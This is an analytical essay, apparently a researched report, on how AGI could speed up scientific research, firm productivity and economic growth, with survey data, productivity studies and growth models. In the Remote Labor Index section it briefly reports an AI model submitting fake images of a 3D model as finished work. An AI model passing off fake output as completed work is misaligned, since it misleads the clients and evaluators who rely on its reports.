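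An earlier automated project made materials faster than it could reliably identify them. In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their robotic A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new, partly because the automated analysis had misidentified samples.

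Automation is also limited by its cost and by the kinds of experiment it can handle. James Zou, who builds AI research systems at Stanford, told Hall that the experiments laboratories can automate are mostly certain kinds of chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate. Existing automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive, though the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of them, according to Google DeepMind. Even with the best robots, researchers would still have to wait for cell lines to grow.

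Some delays in biology research have little to do with the biology itself, though. Asimov Press' *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* attributes them partly to high profit margins and strong patents, which give suppliers less reason to make experiments cheaper and faster. AGI systems could design better equipment, and competition might then lower costs and speed up experiments, as it did to a greater extent in electronics. That could remove a wait of weeks for a part or delivery, but not the hours or days that biological processes take.

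### What scientists report so far

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines the survey that Gamble discusses with data on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models. Researchers said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. For someone who works 45 hours a week, saving seven is like getting through 18% more work.

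Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking the AI's output. If the seven hours don't already account for this checking, a researcher who spends a quarter of them on it gets only about 13% more work done.

Forty-four percent of the researchers said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research over the past two years, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Almost a quarter said physical experiments or data collection held them back, and about a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering said so. Hall cautions that the survey recruited people through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. The survey also didn't assess whether the untested hypotheses were any good.

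*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), OpenAI's study of what scientists ask AI for, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading made up 28% of the average scientist's research messages and writing 27%, according to a Chinese summary, 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026). Scientists followed up on about a third of their requests to ask for an explanation, a check or a revision. For the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. A follow-up shows that a person was still involved, though not necessarily that the AI made a mistake.

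The study also surveyed 251 of the scientists, who estimated they worked about 1.9 times as fast with AI. They thought coding would take nearly three times as long without it, and coming up with ideas twice as long. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports that about 45% said the need to check and correct AI's answers limited the answers' value. The participants had chosen to join a programme offering free access to AI, and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

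In the same survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) notes that this measures expectations, not observed progress. The scientists imagined an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, and about half expected AI to bring it three to six years sooner. That is a speed-up by a factor of 1.4 to 2.5, well below Amodei's factor of ten, though many of them may have been thinking of today's AI rather than AGI.

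Usage figures may also reflect convenience more than need. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) examined about 207,000 research sessions with Claude. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), scientists used it most where it already performs well, and not on the problems they consider hardest. A Japanese series for biologists, *AIはバイオ研究者の生き方をどう変えるか*, suggests this is because a scientist can see at once whether AI has improved a paragraph, but may need an experiment to find out whether it is right about a protein. In an informal vote at a drug industry meeting in London in April, attended by about 300 people, only 1% of those who voted named the laboratory bench as a place where AI was creating value.

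### Which fields could speed up most?

The table shows how many successive experiments each field could fit into ten years if thinking took no time. The experiment lengths are examples, since they vary widely within a field.

| Field | What a typical test requires | Time for one round | Rounds in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | A computer to check a proof | 1 hour | 88,000 |
| AI research | A small training run | 1 day | 3,650 |
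| Chemistry | Making and measuring a compound | 2 days | 1,800 |
| Cell biology | Growing and treating cells | 2 weeks | 260 |
| Animal research | Treating and observing mice | 6 months | 20 |
| Medicine | A Phase II trial | 2.5 years | 4 |

A field that spends little time waiting on physical experiments could speed up enormously before that waiting became its main limit, though large simulations and training runs would still need computing power. In medicine, faster thinking would help little unless the trials themselves change, because the time they take limits the overall speed-up (Amdahl's law).

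Fields are also less uniform than the table suggests. Much of genomics consists of analysing existing data, as the agents did in the mouse-brain study. OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026) describes scientists using coding agents to modernise genomics software, much of it written by small academic teams with little engineering experience. Genomic analysis could speed up almost as much as computer science, until it produced a lead that needed experimental testing.

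Work can also move from the laboratory to the computer. Finding the shape of a protein used to take months or years of experiments, but AlphaFold, an AI model from Google DeepMind, can now often predict it in minutes. It could learn this because scientists had spent decades measuring protein structures and putting them in a public database. Nobody has yet collected data of that quality for most questions about how drugs affect living cells, so a team of AGI systems working on them might first have to order a very large number of experiments.

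## How would the gains spread through firms and industries?

A discovery or a faster way of doing routine work raises production only when firms put it to use. They have to adopt the new tool, reorganise their work around it, check what it produces and sell the result. Prices then have to fall before customers in other industries benefit.

Even when nothing goes wrong, a large cut in the cost of a task can lead to a much smaller cut in the price of the final product. Suppose agents can do 40% of the work of bridge design firms at a tenth of the usual cost. A firm that uses them cuts its costs by 36%. If firms with half the industry's sales do so, the industry's average cost falls by 18%, and strong competition might bring design fees down by the same amount. Design makes up 5% of the cost of a bridge, so towns would pay 0.9% less for one.

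### Where the gain can stop

| Step | What has to happen | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | The firm buys the tool and connects it to its records | Poor data, high prices, privacy rules |
| Reorganisation | Staff change who does what | Old systems, lack of time or skill |
| Checking | Somebody takes responsibility for the result | Liability, licensing, too few reviewers |
| Sale | Customers want more, or something better | Lack of demand |
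| Lower prices | Competitors force the firm to pass on its savings | Weak competition |
| Benefits elsewhere | Other industries use the cheaper product | The product is a small part of their costs |

Poor data can stop the process at the first step. An agent designing a replacement bridge needs the drawings of the old one, which may exist only on paper in the town's archive. Price is another obstacle. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues of SemiAnalysis argue that many tasks already aren't worth the price of using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and they expect AI's effects to become even more uneven across the economy.

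Liability can cancel the saving from using an agent. Suppose an engineer's 80 hours of calculations cost $8,000 and an agent could save the office nearly all of that, but a serious error that nobody catches costs the office $1 million. If using the agent adds one such error per 1,000 designs, the expected cost is $1,000 per design, and the office still saves nearly $7,000. If it adds one per 100, the expected cost is $10,000, which is more than the saving. The office would then have to pay somebody to check the calculations, and its insurer might insist on it.

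Licensing laws can require a human to check the work of AI agents. American states require a licensed engineer to take responsibility for the design of a public bridge, and an AI agent can't hold a licence. If a proper review takes eight hours, one engineer can approve five designs a week, however many the agents produce. If each design used to take the engineer 80 hours, that is still a tenfold gain, but the review requirement prevents a larger one.

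### From code to customers

Researchers know most about software, because developers adopted AI early and their tools record nearly everything they do. The first results conflicted. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three company experiments with 4,867 developers, in which those with an early code-completion tool finished 26% more tasks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller randomised trial that METR ran in 2025 on more demanding work. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

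That result is now out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both uncertainty ranges include zero. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

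A few missing tasks like that could hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks on which AI saves no time, and one 20-hour task that it cuts to two hours. The work takes 40 hours without AI and 22 with it, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. If the developer withholds the long task, the experiment shows no speed-up.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used company records to follow 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief ordered a doubling of output in June 2025. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before adding them to the product. Developers averaged 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company met its target in the tenth month.

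The order alone changed little. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and then grew with use. The heaviest users produced about three times as much as before, while light users gained nothing. After allowing for changes that affected everyone at the company, the researchers attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to AI. The true effect could be as high as 2.1 times if AI also caused those general changes. It could also be lower, since developers chose how much to use AI and some of the stricter methods produced much smaller estimates.

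The extra work moved the bottleneck to review. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is reassuring, but a change can make software harder to maintain for years without anyone reversing it.

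The study doesn't show whether the company sold more software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) comes closer to showing this. It used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and compared each person who adopted AI with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

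| Output per developer | After adopting AI, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every stage. Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, so more output from the first stage is a poor replacement for effort at the second. At that elasticity, if two steps are equally important, unlimited code would raise output by only 26% unless people also put more effort into the second step.

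The number of releases may understate the gain, because a new version can contain more features than it used to. But customers' use of new software also provides little evidence of a gain. Demirer and colleagues examined four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, though by very different amounts in each store, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release hasn't grown in any of them. A larger share of new apps also fails to find even a modest audience.

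The new apps may be worse, or people may need time to discover the good ones. The data can't show which explanation is right, and they leave out software that firms write for their own use, where much of the benefit could be. Still, the app stores show that producing something much faster doesn't create customers for it. It may be easier to speed up review than to increase demand. The researchers in Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* expect better AI to relieve the bottlenecks in the later, human-led stages of development.

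### Can an agent finish a whole job?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 complete projects from many kinds of computer work, including animation, building design, audio production and data analysis. Most of the projects came from professionals on the freelance site Upwork. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the average cost was $633. An agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if a reasonable client would accept its work and the work meets the instructions at least as well as the professional's does.

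| Date | Best agent | Projects completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the November score as about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Some of the sixteenfold rise over 13 months came from better ways of organising the agents. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that in July a second agent played a demanding client and sent work back until it accepted the result or the money ran out.

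An agent that succeeds on 41% of projects can save clients much less than 41% of their costs, because they also pay for its failed attempts. Suppose each attempt costs $150, the spending limit for Fable 5 in July, and the client hires a professional whenever the agent fails. A $633 project then costs about $520 on average, a saving of 18%. A $200 project would cost about $267, so the client would do better to hire the professional from the start. The client also has to notice the failures. In one case, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, which the judges could detect only by opening the model. AI judges overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold, so they weren't a good substitute for human judges.

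The index also leaves out work that requires physical labour, contact with other people or a long wait to see whether it succeeded. These are some of the most likely bottlenecks. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the business scholar Ethan Mollick similarly considers the model "almost" AGI at tasks on a computer, but points out that using a computer is only one part of most jobs.

Epoch AI staff gave six models 11 tasks from their own office work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The best model scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, none of which met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A graphic that meets two thirds of the requirements still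 needs somebody to finish it, which may take nearly as long as starting again.

### A rising tide or crashing waves?

Firms could prepare more easily if AI improved gradually across all their work than if it suddenly mastered one kind of job after another. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a study from MIT FutureTech (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), calls the first pattern a rising tide and the second a crashing wave. The researchers gave 41 models thousands of written tasks from across the American economy. Workers with experience of each task judged whether a manager would accept the answer without edits.

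The evidence favoured a rising tide. The best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% in mid-2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Across all the models, making a task ten times as long reduced the success rate by only about seven percentage points, a much gentler decline than METR has found in software. If progress continued at the same rate, models would complete 88% to 97% of these tasks to a just good enough standard by 2030.

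The jump in the Remote Labor Index looks more like a wave, but the two results may be compatible. Suppose a project has ten tasks and fails if any one of them fails. If the agent succeeds at each task 60% of the time, it completes fewer than 1% of projects. At 70% it completes about 3%, at 90% about 35%, and at 95% about 60%. Steady improvement on single tasks can therefore lead to a sudden jump in completed projects once few weak steps remain. Workers might see AI take over their tasks gradually, while a firm that sells finished projects might find within a year or two that its clients no longer need it.

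Mertens and colleagues measured what AI can do, not what firms use it for. Their instructions contained all the information a model needed, whereas a real firm may have to gather it from several old systems and from what colleagues remember. The study also included only tasks where AI seemed likely to cut the time needed by at least 10%. Mertens and colleagues expect the cost of fitting AI into everyday work to slow adoption, especially in smaller firms.

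### A software firm and a restaurant

AI adoption varies far more between industries than AI's ability does. In mid-2025, about one in four American businesses in the information sector, which includes software publishers, told the Census Bureau that they used AI, roughly ten times the share among hotels and restaurants. Those figures are over a year old, and adoption has risen since. It is now close to universal among developers, with over 70% using AI daily in a 2026 survey that He and colleagues cite.

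The gap exists because writing menus and staff rotas is a small part of running a restaurant, and doing it instantly would leave the cooks and waiters as busy as before. AI can do much of that written work. In the MIT FutureTech study, models succeeded at 65% of the written tasks in food preparation and serving, compared with 56% in computing and mathematics, though part of the difference is because the food tasks were much shorter.

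A software firm can give agents most of its work and send the finished product to a million customers without hiring delivery staff. A restaurant still has to cook every meal and has a limited number of tables. Cheaper software could help it with orders, stock and accounts, but a large rise in output per worker would require robots in the kitchen or a different way of serving food. Agents could design both, but someone would still have to build and install the equipment.

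Software firms also face physical and human limits, such as their customers' patience, and restaurants can move some tasks to a computer, for example by letting customers order on a screen. But the two industries still differ too much for a productivity figure for software developers to serve as a forecast for restaurant workers.

### Why productivity may dip first

Reorganisation costs money before it earns any. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who produce 100 units of output a year. For two years, ten of them stop their normal work to clean up the firm's data, write new procedures and train colleagues to use agents, and output falls to 90 units a year. In the third year all 100 return to work and output rises to 120, which makes up for the 20 units lost. On a graph, the firm's productivity dips and then climbs well above where it started, roughly in the shape of a J.

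The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the "productivity J-curve". It arises partly because official figures mostly don't count new procedures and skills as output, even though they are an investment, like a new machine. Productivity therefore looks worse than it is while firms are building them. Later it looks better than it is, because some of the gains attributed to current workers come from the earlier investment.

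Electric motors followed a similar course. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the factory around the flow of work. As He and colleagues note, computers also brought gains only after a delay, once firms had changed their workflows and learned new skills.

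AI adoption shows signs of a J-curve. Kristina McElheran and colleagues found that American manufacturers that adopted AI tended to become less productive at first, with older firms losing the most. Early adopters later grew faster than others. The software company's ten-month wait fits the pattern too, although its output didn't dip. Its developers also had unlimited access to AI tools, which most firms wouldn't provide.

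The theory is easy to misuse, because a technology that never pays off also starts with costs and no gains. If AI's benefits are only delayed, firms that reorganised early should be pulling ahead of similar firms that bought the same tools and changed nothing else. If neither group has gained after several years, the tools probably don't help much.

### Could AGI systems do the reorganising?

Managers had to work out how to use past technologies, such as the motor, and how to redesign factories around them. An AGI system could study a firm's records, find the delays, write the missing software and teach the staff. Reorganisation is mostly intellectual work, so by definition AGI should be able to do most of it, which would make the dip shorter and cheaper. A team of agents that had succeeded in one firm could also be copied to others, whereas a consultant's lessons spread slowly from client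 to client.

Better analysis also doesn't shorten every part of a reorganisation. Employees may resist a plan that removes their jobs, and managers may protect their departments. A hospital or bank can't switch off its old system for a month while it tests a new one. An excellent plan would help with these problems, but people would still have to agree to it.

New firms could avoid much of the difficulty because they start without old systems or departments. At the software company, adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases created since 2022 and by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones, which suggests that a fresh start helps. Users are already trying this on a tiny scale. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions that Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to start a profitable business.

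New firms change an industry only as fast as they win customers. Suppose they need a tenth of the usual labour for each unit of output, start with 1% of the market and double their share every year. After two years they have 4% of the market, and the industry is only about 4% more productive. After six years they have 64%, and the industry is 2.4 times as productive. Such growth would be extraordinary for firms that need buildings or equipment. It is more plausible in software or advice, where a firm run by agents could serve new customers by renting more computing power. Existing firms in those industries might also copy its methods rather than lose their customers.

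New firms would also need licences, insurance and a reputation. An insurer that wants to be 95% sure that fewer than one design in 1,000 has a serious error needs a record of about 3,000 designs with no serious errors. A team of agents could produce 3,000 bridge designs in a few days, but the insurer would have to wait for towns to build the bridges and for traffic to use them.

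## How much faster could the whole economy grow?

National growth will change much only if the gains from AI spread far beyond software and design. The long-run trend is also hard to shift. Charles Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, points out that US growth has stayed close to 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. At that rate, income per person doubles about every 35 years. Forecasts for an economy with advanced AI range from about 2.5% a year in 2075 to output that doubles every year. The forecasters mostly use similar equations and disagree mainly about how much work machines will take over and how soon.

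### A hundred million new workers

In a draft essay, Cunningham puts 100 million human-equivalent AI systems into a standard growth model. His AGI can do every task a person can do, including physical tasks through a robot, so his definition goes beyond intellectual work. He supposes that all the systems work in the United States and that their number doubles every year. The model is

output = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

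where A is the level of technology, K is capital such as buildings and machines, and L is the number of workers, human or AI. The exponent on L is two thirds because workers receive about two thirds of national income.

If L doubles and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of 2^(2/3), or 59%. (Cunningham's draft gives a third, which is too low for this formula.) The United States has about 170 million workers, so the AI systems would soon outnumber them:

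| Years after AGI arrives | AI workers | All workers, compared with before | Output with the same capital and technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million | 1.6 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 | 200 million | 2.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 3 | 800 million | 5.7 times | 3.2 times |
| 5 | 3.2 billion | 20 times | 7.3 times |

The larger output then pays for more buildings and machines. Once capital grows as fast as the AI workforce, output doubles every year too. Technology also improves faster, because its growth rate in the model is proportional to that of the research workforce. If research labour doubles every year instead of growing by 5%, technology improves 20 times as fast.

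An economy that doubled every year would be about a thousand times its original size after ten years. Anyone who finds that unbelievable has to doubt either the model or the premise, and there are good reasons to doubt both.

Economists developed the model for economies in which workers and machines increase by a few per cent a year. In the last row of the table, 20 times as many workers share the same machines, yet under the formula the added workers still produce a lot. Capital would also have to grow at an unprecedented pace. The US capital stock is worth roughly two and a half years of output, so investing a fifth of output adds about 8% to it each year, before subtracting wear and tear. For the stock to double every year at that rate of investment, each building and machine would have to produce roughly ten times as much as it does now.

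The premise also has a gap, because Cunningham counts about one AI worker per chip, but his definition requires workers to be able to lay bricks, which a chip can't do without a robot.

He also answers several other objections. Suppose adoption is so slow that each year closes only about 3.4% of the gap between actual and possible output. If possible output doubles every year, actual output still nearly triples in five years. Regulators would have to hold back more output every year, while the reward for evading them kept growing. And if people insist on a human teacher or therapist, they will pay more for one, but the output of everything else can keep doubling.

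Cunningham replies to the bottleneck argument that if some essential task still needs a person, AGI in his sense hasn't arrived. That is correct, but it changes the question from how fast the economy could grow to when machines will be able to do everything. Many experts expect much less growth, even from very capable AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them about a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. They expected growth through 2050 to be only about 1.5 percentage points higher than with slow AI progress.

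### Weak links

Jones accepts that machines may one day do every task and that growth may then accelerate, but he expects bottlenecks, which he calls "weak links", to delay this. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet its owner isn't 100 million times as productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate. The large gains therefore come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) draws on this argument to predict a modest effect on growth in the medium term, even if AI keeps improving very rapidly.

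The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 0.5, the usual formula for combining the parts of an economy becomes

total output = 1 / (s/a + (1 − s)/b)

Here s is the share of the economy that AI transforms, a is that part's output compared with before, and b is the same ratio for the rest. Software makes up about 2% of US output. If AI supplied unlimited software and nothing else changed, s/a would fall to zero and total output would be 1/0.98 times its earlier level, a gain of about 2%. If AI supplied unlimited output from sectors worth half the economy, total output would double (1/0.5).

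Jones and Tonetti (2026) derive the general version in *Past Automation and Future A.I* and prefer an elasticity of 0.3. The table applies their formula to four cases.

| Share of the economy with unlimited output | Total at elasticity 0.3 | Total at elasticity 0.5 | Total at elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third (all work a person could do remotely) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
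| Half | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

These cases assume that people in the remaining sectors work as before and that nobody joins them. If the people and equipment no longer needed in the automated half of the economy moved to the other half, total output at an elasticity of 0.5 would quadruple instead of doubling. A programmer can't quickly become an electrician, but many people could change jobs over ten or twenty years, so the table probably understates the long-run gain.

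Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, using an estimate of how automation has worked in the past. They find that since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most of the benefit came from giving machines more tasks. If automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87% of the later growth in US business productivity (output from given amounts of labour and capital) would not have happened.

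If these patterns continue, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with steady growth. In a second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth then starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income in the model becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

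The historical estimate is fragile. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each period, and they call this measurement "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half the measured rate, the estimated minimum for the machines' advantage would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

Their model conflicts less with Cunningham's conclusion than the slow forecast suggests. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes in both simulations, though more than a century later in the slow one. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls back towards the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which is 0.5% a year in the model.

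*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* cites this paper as a good example of the disagreement, which it attributes largely to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. The timing of automation matters as much. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) compares its author's forecast of at least 30% growth by 2040 with the 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, apparently from a later version of the paper. The author attributes the higher forecast to earlier automation.

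### Growth that follows computing power

Some tasks may stay with people without slowing economic growth. Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, growing food or maintaining roads, must expand for the economy to keep growing, or its price rises without limit. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can grow indefinitely while the amount of it stays fixed. Restrepo's possible examples include crafts, hospitality, court judgments and academic economics.

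Restrepo assumes that, with enough computing power, AGI can do all work, including physical work through computer-controlled machines. If so, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work. If people kept one essential task while AI did the rest, the supply of everything else would keep growing, and that task would become more and more valuable until it was worth automating, even with a very large amount of computing power. Supplementary work never becomes that valuable, so people can keep doing some of it.

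Leaving out supplementary work, total output in the long run is

output = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace the people still working, and A is the output from each unit. Human work and computing power now add together, so a shortage of people no longer limits what computers can produce. If Q and H are both 100, doubling the computing power raises output by 50%. If Q has reached 900, doubling it raises output by 90%. Eventually output grows as fast as computing power does.

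When AI also does the science, output grows faster still, at

growth of output = growth of computing power × (1 + 1/β)

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a β of 2 and computing power growing 20% a year, output grows 30% a year. Growth in this model doesn't run away to infinity unless the growth of computing power does.

The result describes a distant limit, and Restrepo doesn't say when the economy would reach it. In the model, AGI makes automation possible but not cheap, so firms may leave many tasks to people for a long time while computing power is scarce. Restrepo also takes the growth of computing power as given, although it depends on people building chip factories and power stations. For physical work, Q stands for energy as well as computing.

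*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Tom Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes the feedback that Restrepo leaves out. Better technology in one field helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth explodes if these two loops together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of tasks in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Ord's objection applies here too, because real rounds of improvement take time, but growth could become very fast long before the equations broke down.

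Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't change this result if automation spreads fast enough. The formula for weak links helps to explain why. If u is the share of the economy that still depends on people, then at an elasticity of 0.5, output can't exceed 1/u times its starting level. That ceiling rises as u shrinks. If AI automates a tenth of the remaining work each year, the ceiling rises by 11% a year. If AI automates half of the remaining work each year, the ceiling doubles every year. At an elasticity of 0.3, the ceiling rises by about 5% a year in the first case and 35% in the second.

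Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did a third of all tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which means they took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. Very roughly, automation would have to be six times as fast as it has been since 1950 to raise the ceiling by 11% a year. AGI would probably automate computer work that quickly. Whether it could do the same for physical work depends on how quickly factories can make robots.

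### Factories that build factories

A factory that needs no workers could make the parts for another factory like itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that industry could then double many times without running short of human labour. They call this an "industrial explosion". It would start slowly, because people, perhaps directed by AI, would have to build the first capable robots.

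MacAskill and Moorhouse make two rough calculations of the pace, one of them based on how long factories take to build. Power stations and advanced factories now take one to three years, though Tesla finished its Shanghai car plant in ten months. If automated factories could produce an equal number of new factories in two years, and three quarters of them were doing so at any time, the number of factories would grow 1.75-fold every two years. It would double about every two and a half years, growing by 32% a year.

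Their other calculation starts from the price of a good humanoid robot, about $100,000. If the robot could do a job that pays $50,000 a year and worked about five times as many hours as an employee, its work would be worth $250,000 a year. After $25,000 for electricity, repairs and other costs, it would pay for itself in a little over five months. An owner who reinvested everything could double the number of robots twice a year.

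This payback holds only while robots are scarce. If millions of them competed for the same work and the price of that work fell by 90%, each robot would earn $25,000 a year and only just cover its costs. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect growth to slow when the market saturates, but they also expect robots to get much cheaper. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of total production. If the price of robots fell at the same rate, the $100,000 model would cost about $2,500 after total production grew 100,000-fold. But today's robots can't do most of the jobs in the example.

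Forethought's essay *The Industrial Explosion* describes three stages. People first do physical work under AI direction, then robots replace them in autonomous factories, and finally very small machines build things almost atom by atom. In the first stage, physical output rises about tenfold within a few years. The figure comes from multiplying a doubling of workers' productivity, a tripling from better-run organisations and another doubling as people move from office jobs to manual ones. These are guesses, and the tripling seems especially optimistic given how long firms have taken to reorganise around earlier technologies. Doubling the number of builders would also require more tools and cement.

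In the second stage, with today's physical technology and fully automated thinking, the robot factories could copy themselves about once a year. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Forethought expects the industrial explosion to start later and go more slowly than the explosion in AI research. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology takes perhaps one to four years, and building a robot takes longer than copying a program.

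Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) estimates a similar pace from data on US industry. Official input-output tables record what each industry buys from the others, such as the steel and electricity used to make a machine. In the Forethought interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, Binder explains how to use these tables to estimate how quickly an economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. He finds that output could double roughly once a year, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

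Annual doubling is very fast compared with the growth of the economy as a whole. If Americans invested everything they produced and consumed nothing, the capital stock would grow by about 40% in the first year, before wear and tear. Doubling in a year would therefore require capital that yields at least twice as much as today's average. That is possible for an automated industrial sector, because it could run day and night and wouldn't need to build houses or shops. Binder also expects fast-growing economies to prefer cheap, disposable infrastructure. But an industrial sector that mainly copies itself isn't yet making people much richer, so physical output could double well before living standards did.

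Binder doesn't think raw materials are a hard barrier, and energy use has room to grow. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the world could use 100 times as much energy by capturing the sunlight on less than 2% of its oceans or deserts. Even so, if energy use doubled every year, it would reach that level in under seven years. Extra power stations would also allow more chip factories and data centres, which would supply more AI workers.

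### Could physical work stay with people?

Robotics researchers have long known that some tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines, which is called Moravec's paradox after the roboticist Hans Moravec. For example, a computer can beat any chess player, while a robot may struggle to fold a shirt. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Marc Bara (2025) asks what happens to Restrepo's results if physical tasks take vastly more computing power than intellectual ones, or if machines can never do some physical tasks.

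In Bara's model, output combines intellectual and physical work. If machines do all the first kind and people all the second, then

growth of output = (1 − h) × growth of computing power + h × growth of human physical work

where h is the share of income that goes to physical work. If h is a half, computing power grows 20% a year and people get through 1% more physical work each year, output grows by 10.5% a year. Workers with practical skills would keep half of all income, whereas labour's share falls towards zero in Restrepo's version.

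Even this may be too optimistic, because the formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between intellectual and physical work. If the two are poorer substitutes, as Jones and Tonetti believe, physical work would increasingly limit growth, which would eventually fall towards the 1% rate at which human physical work expands.

Bara also gives a numerical example in which AI can do all the intellectual work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92. These dates deserve little weight, because the example has computing power growing by about 22% a year, whereas Li estimated that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the past year. At that pace, the 92 years would become about 19. The example also treats a figure for the world's computing power per second as a total for the whole year, and it covers only about 500,000 workers. Its more useful conclusion is that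 AI would be able to do all the intellectual work before all the physical work, leaving a long period in which intellectual work is cheap but skilled manual workers are scarce.

### Tools or agents over twenty years

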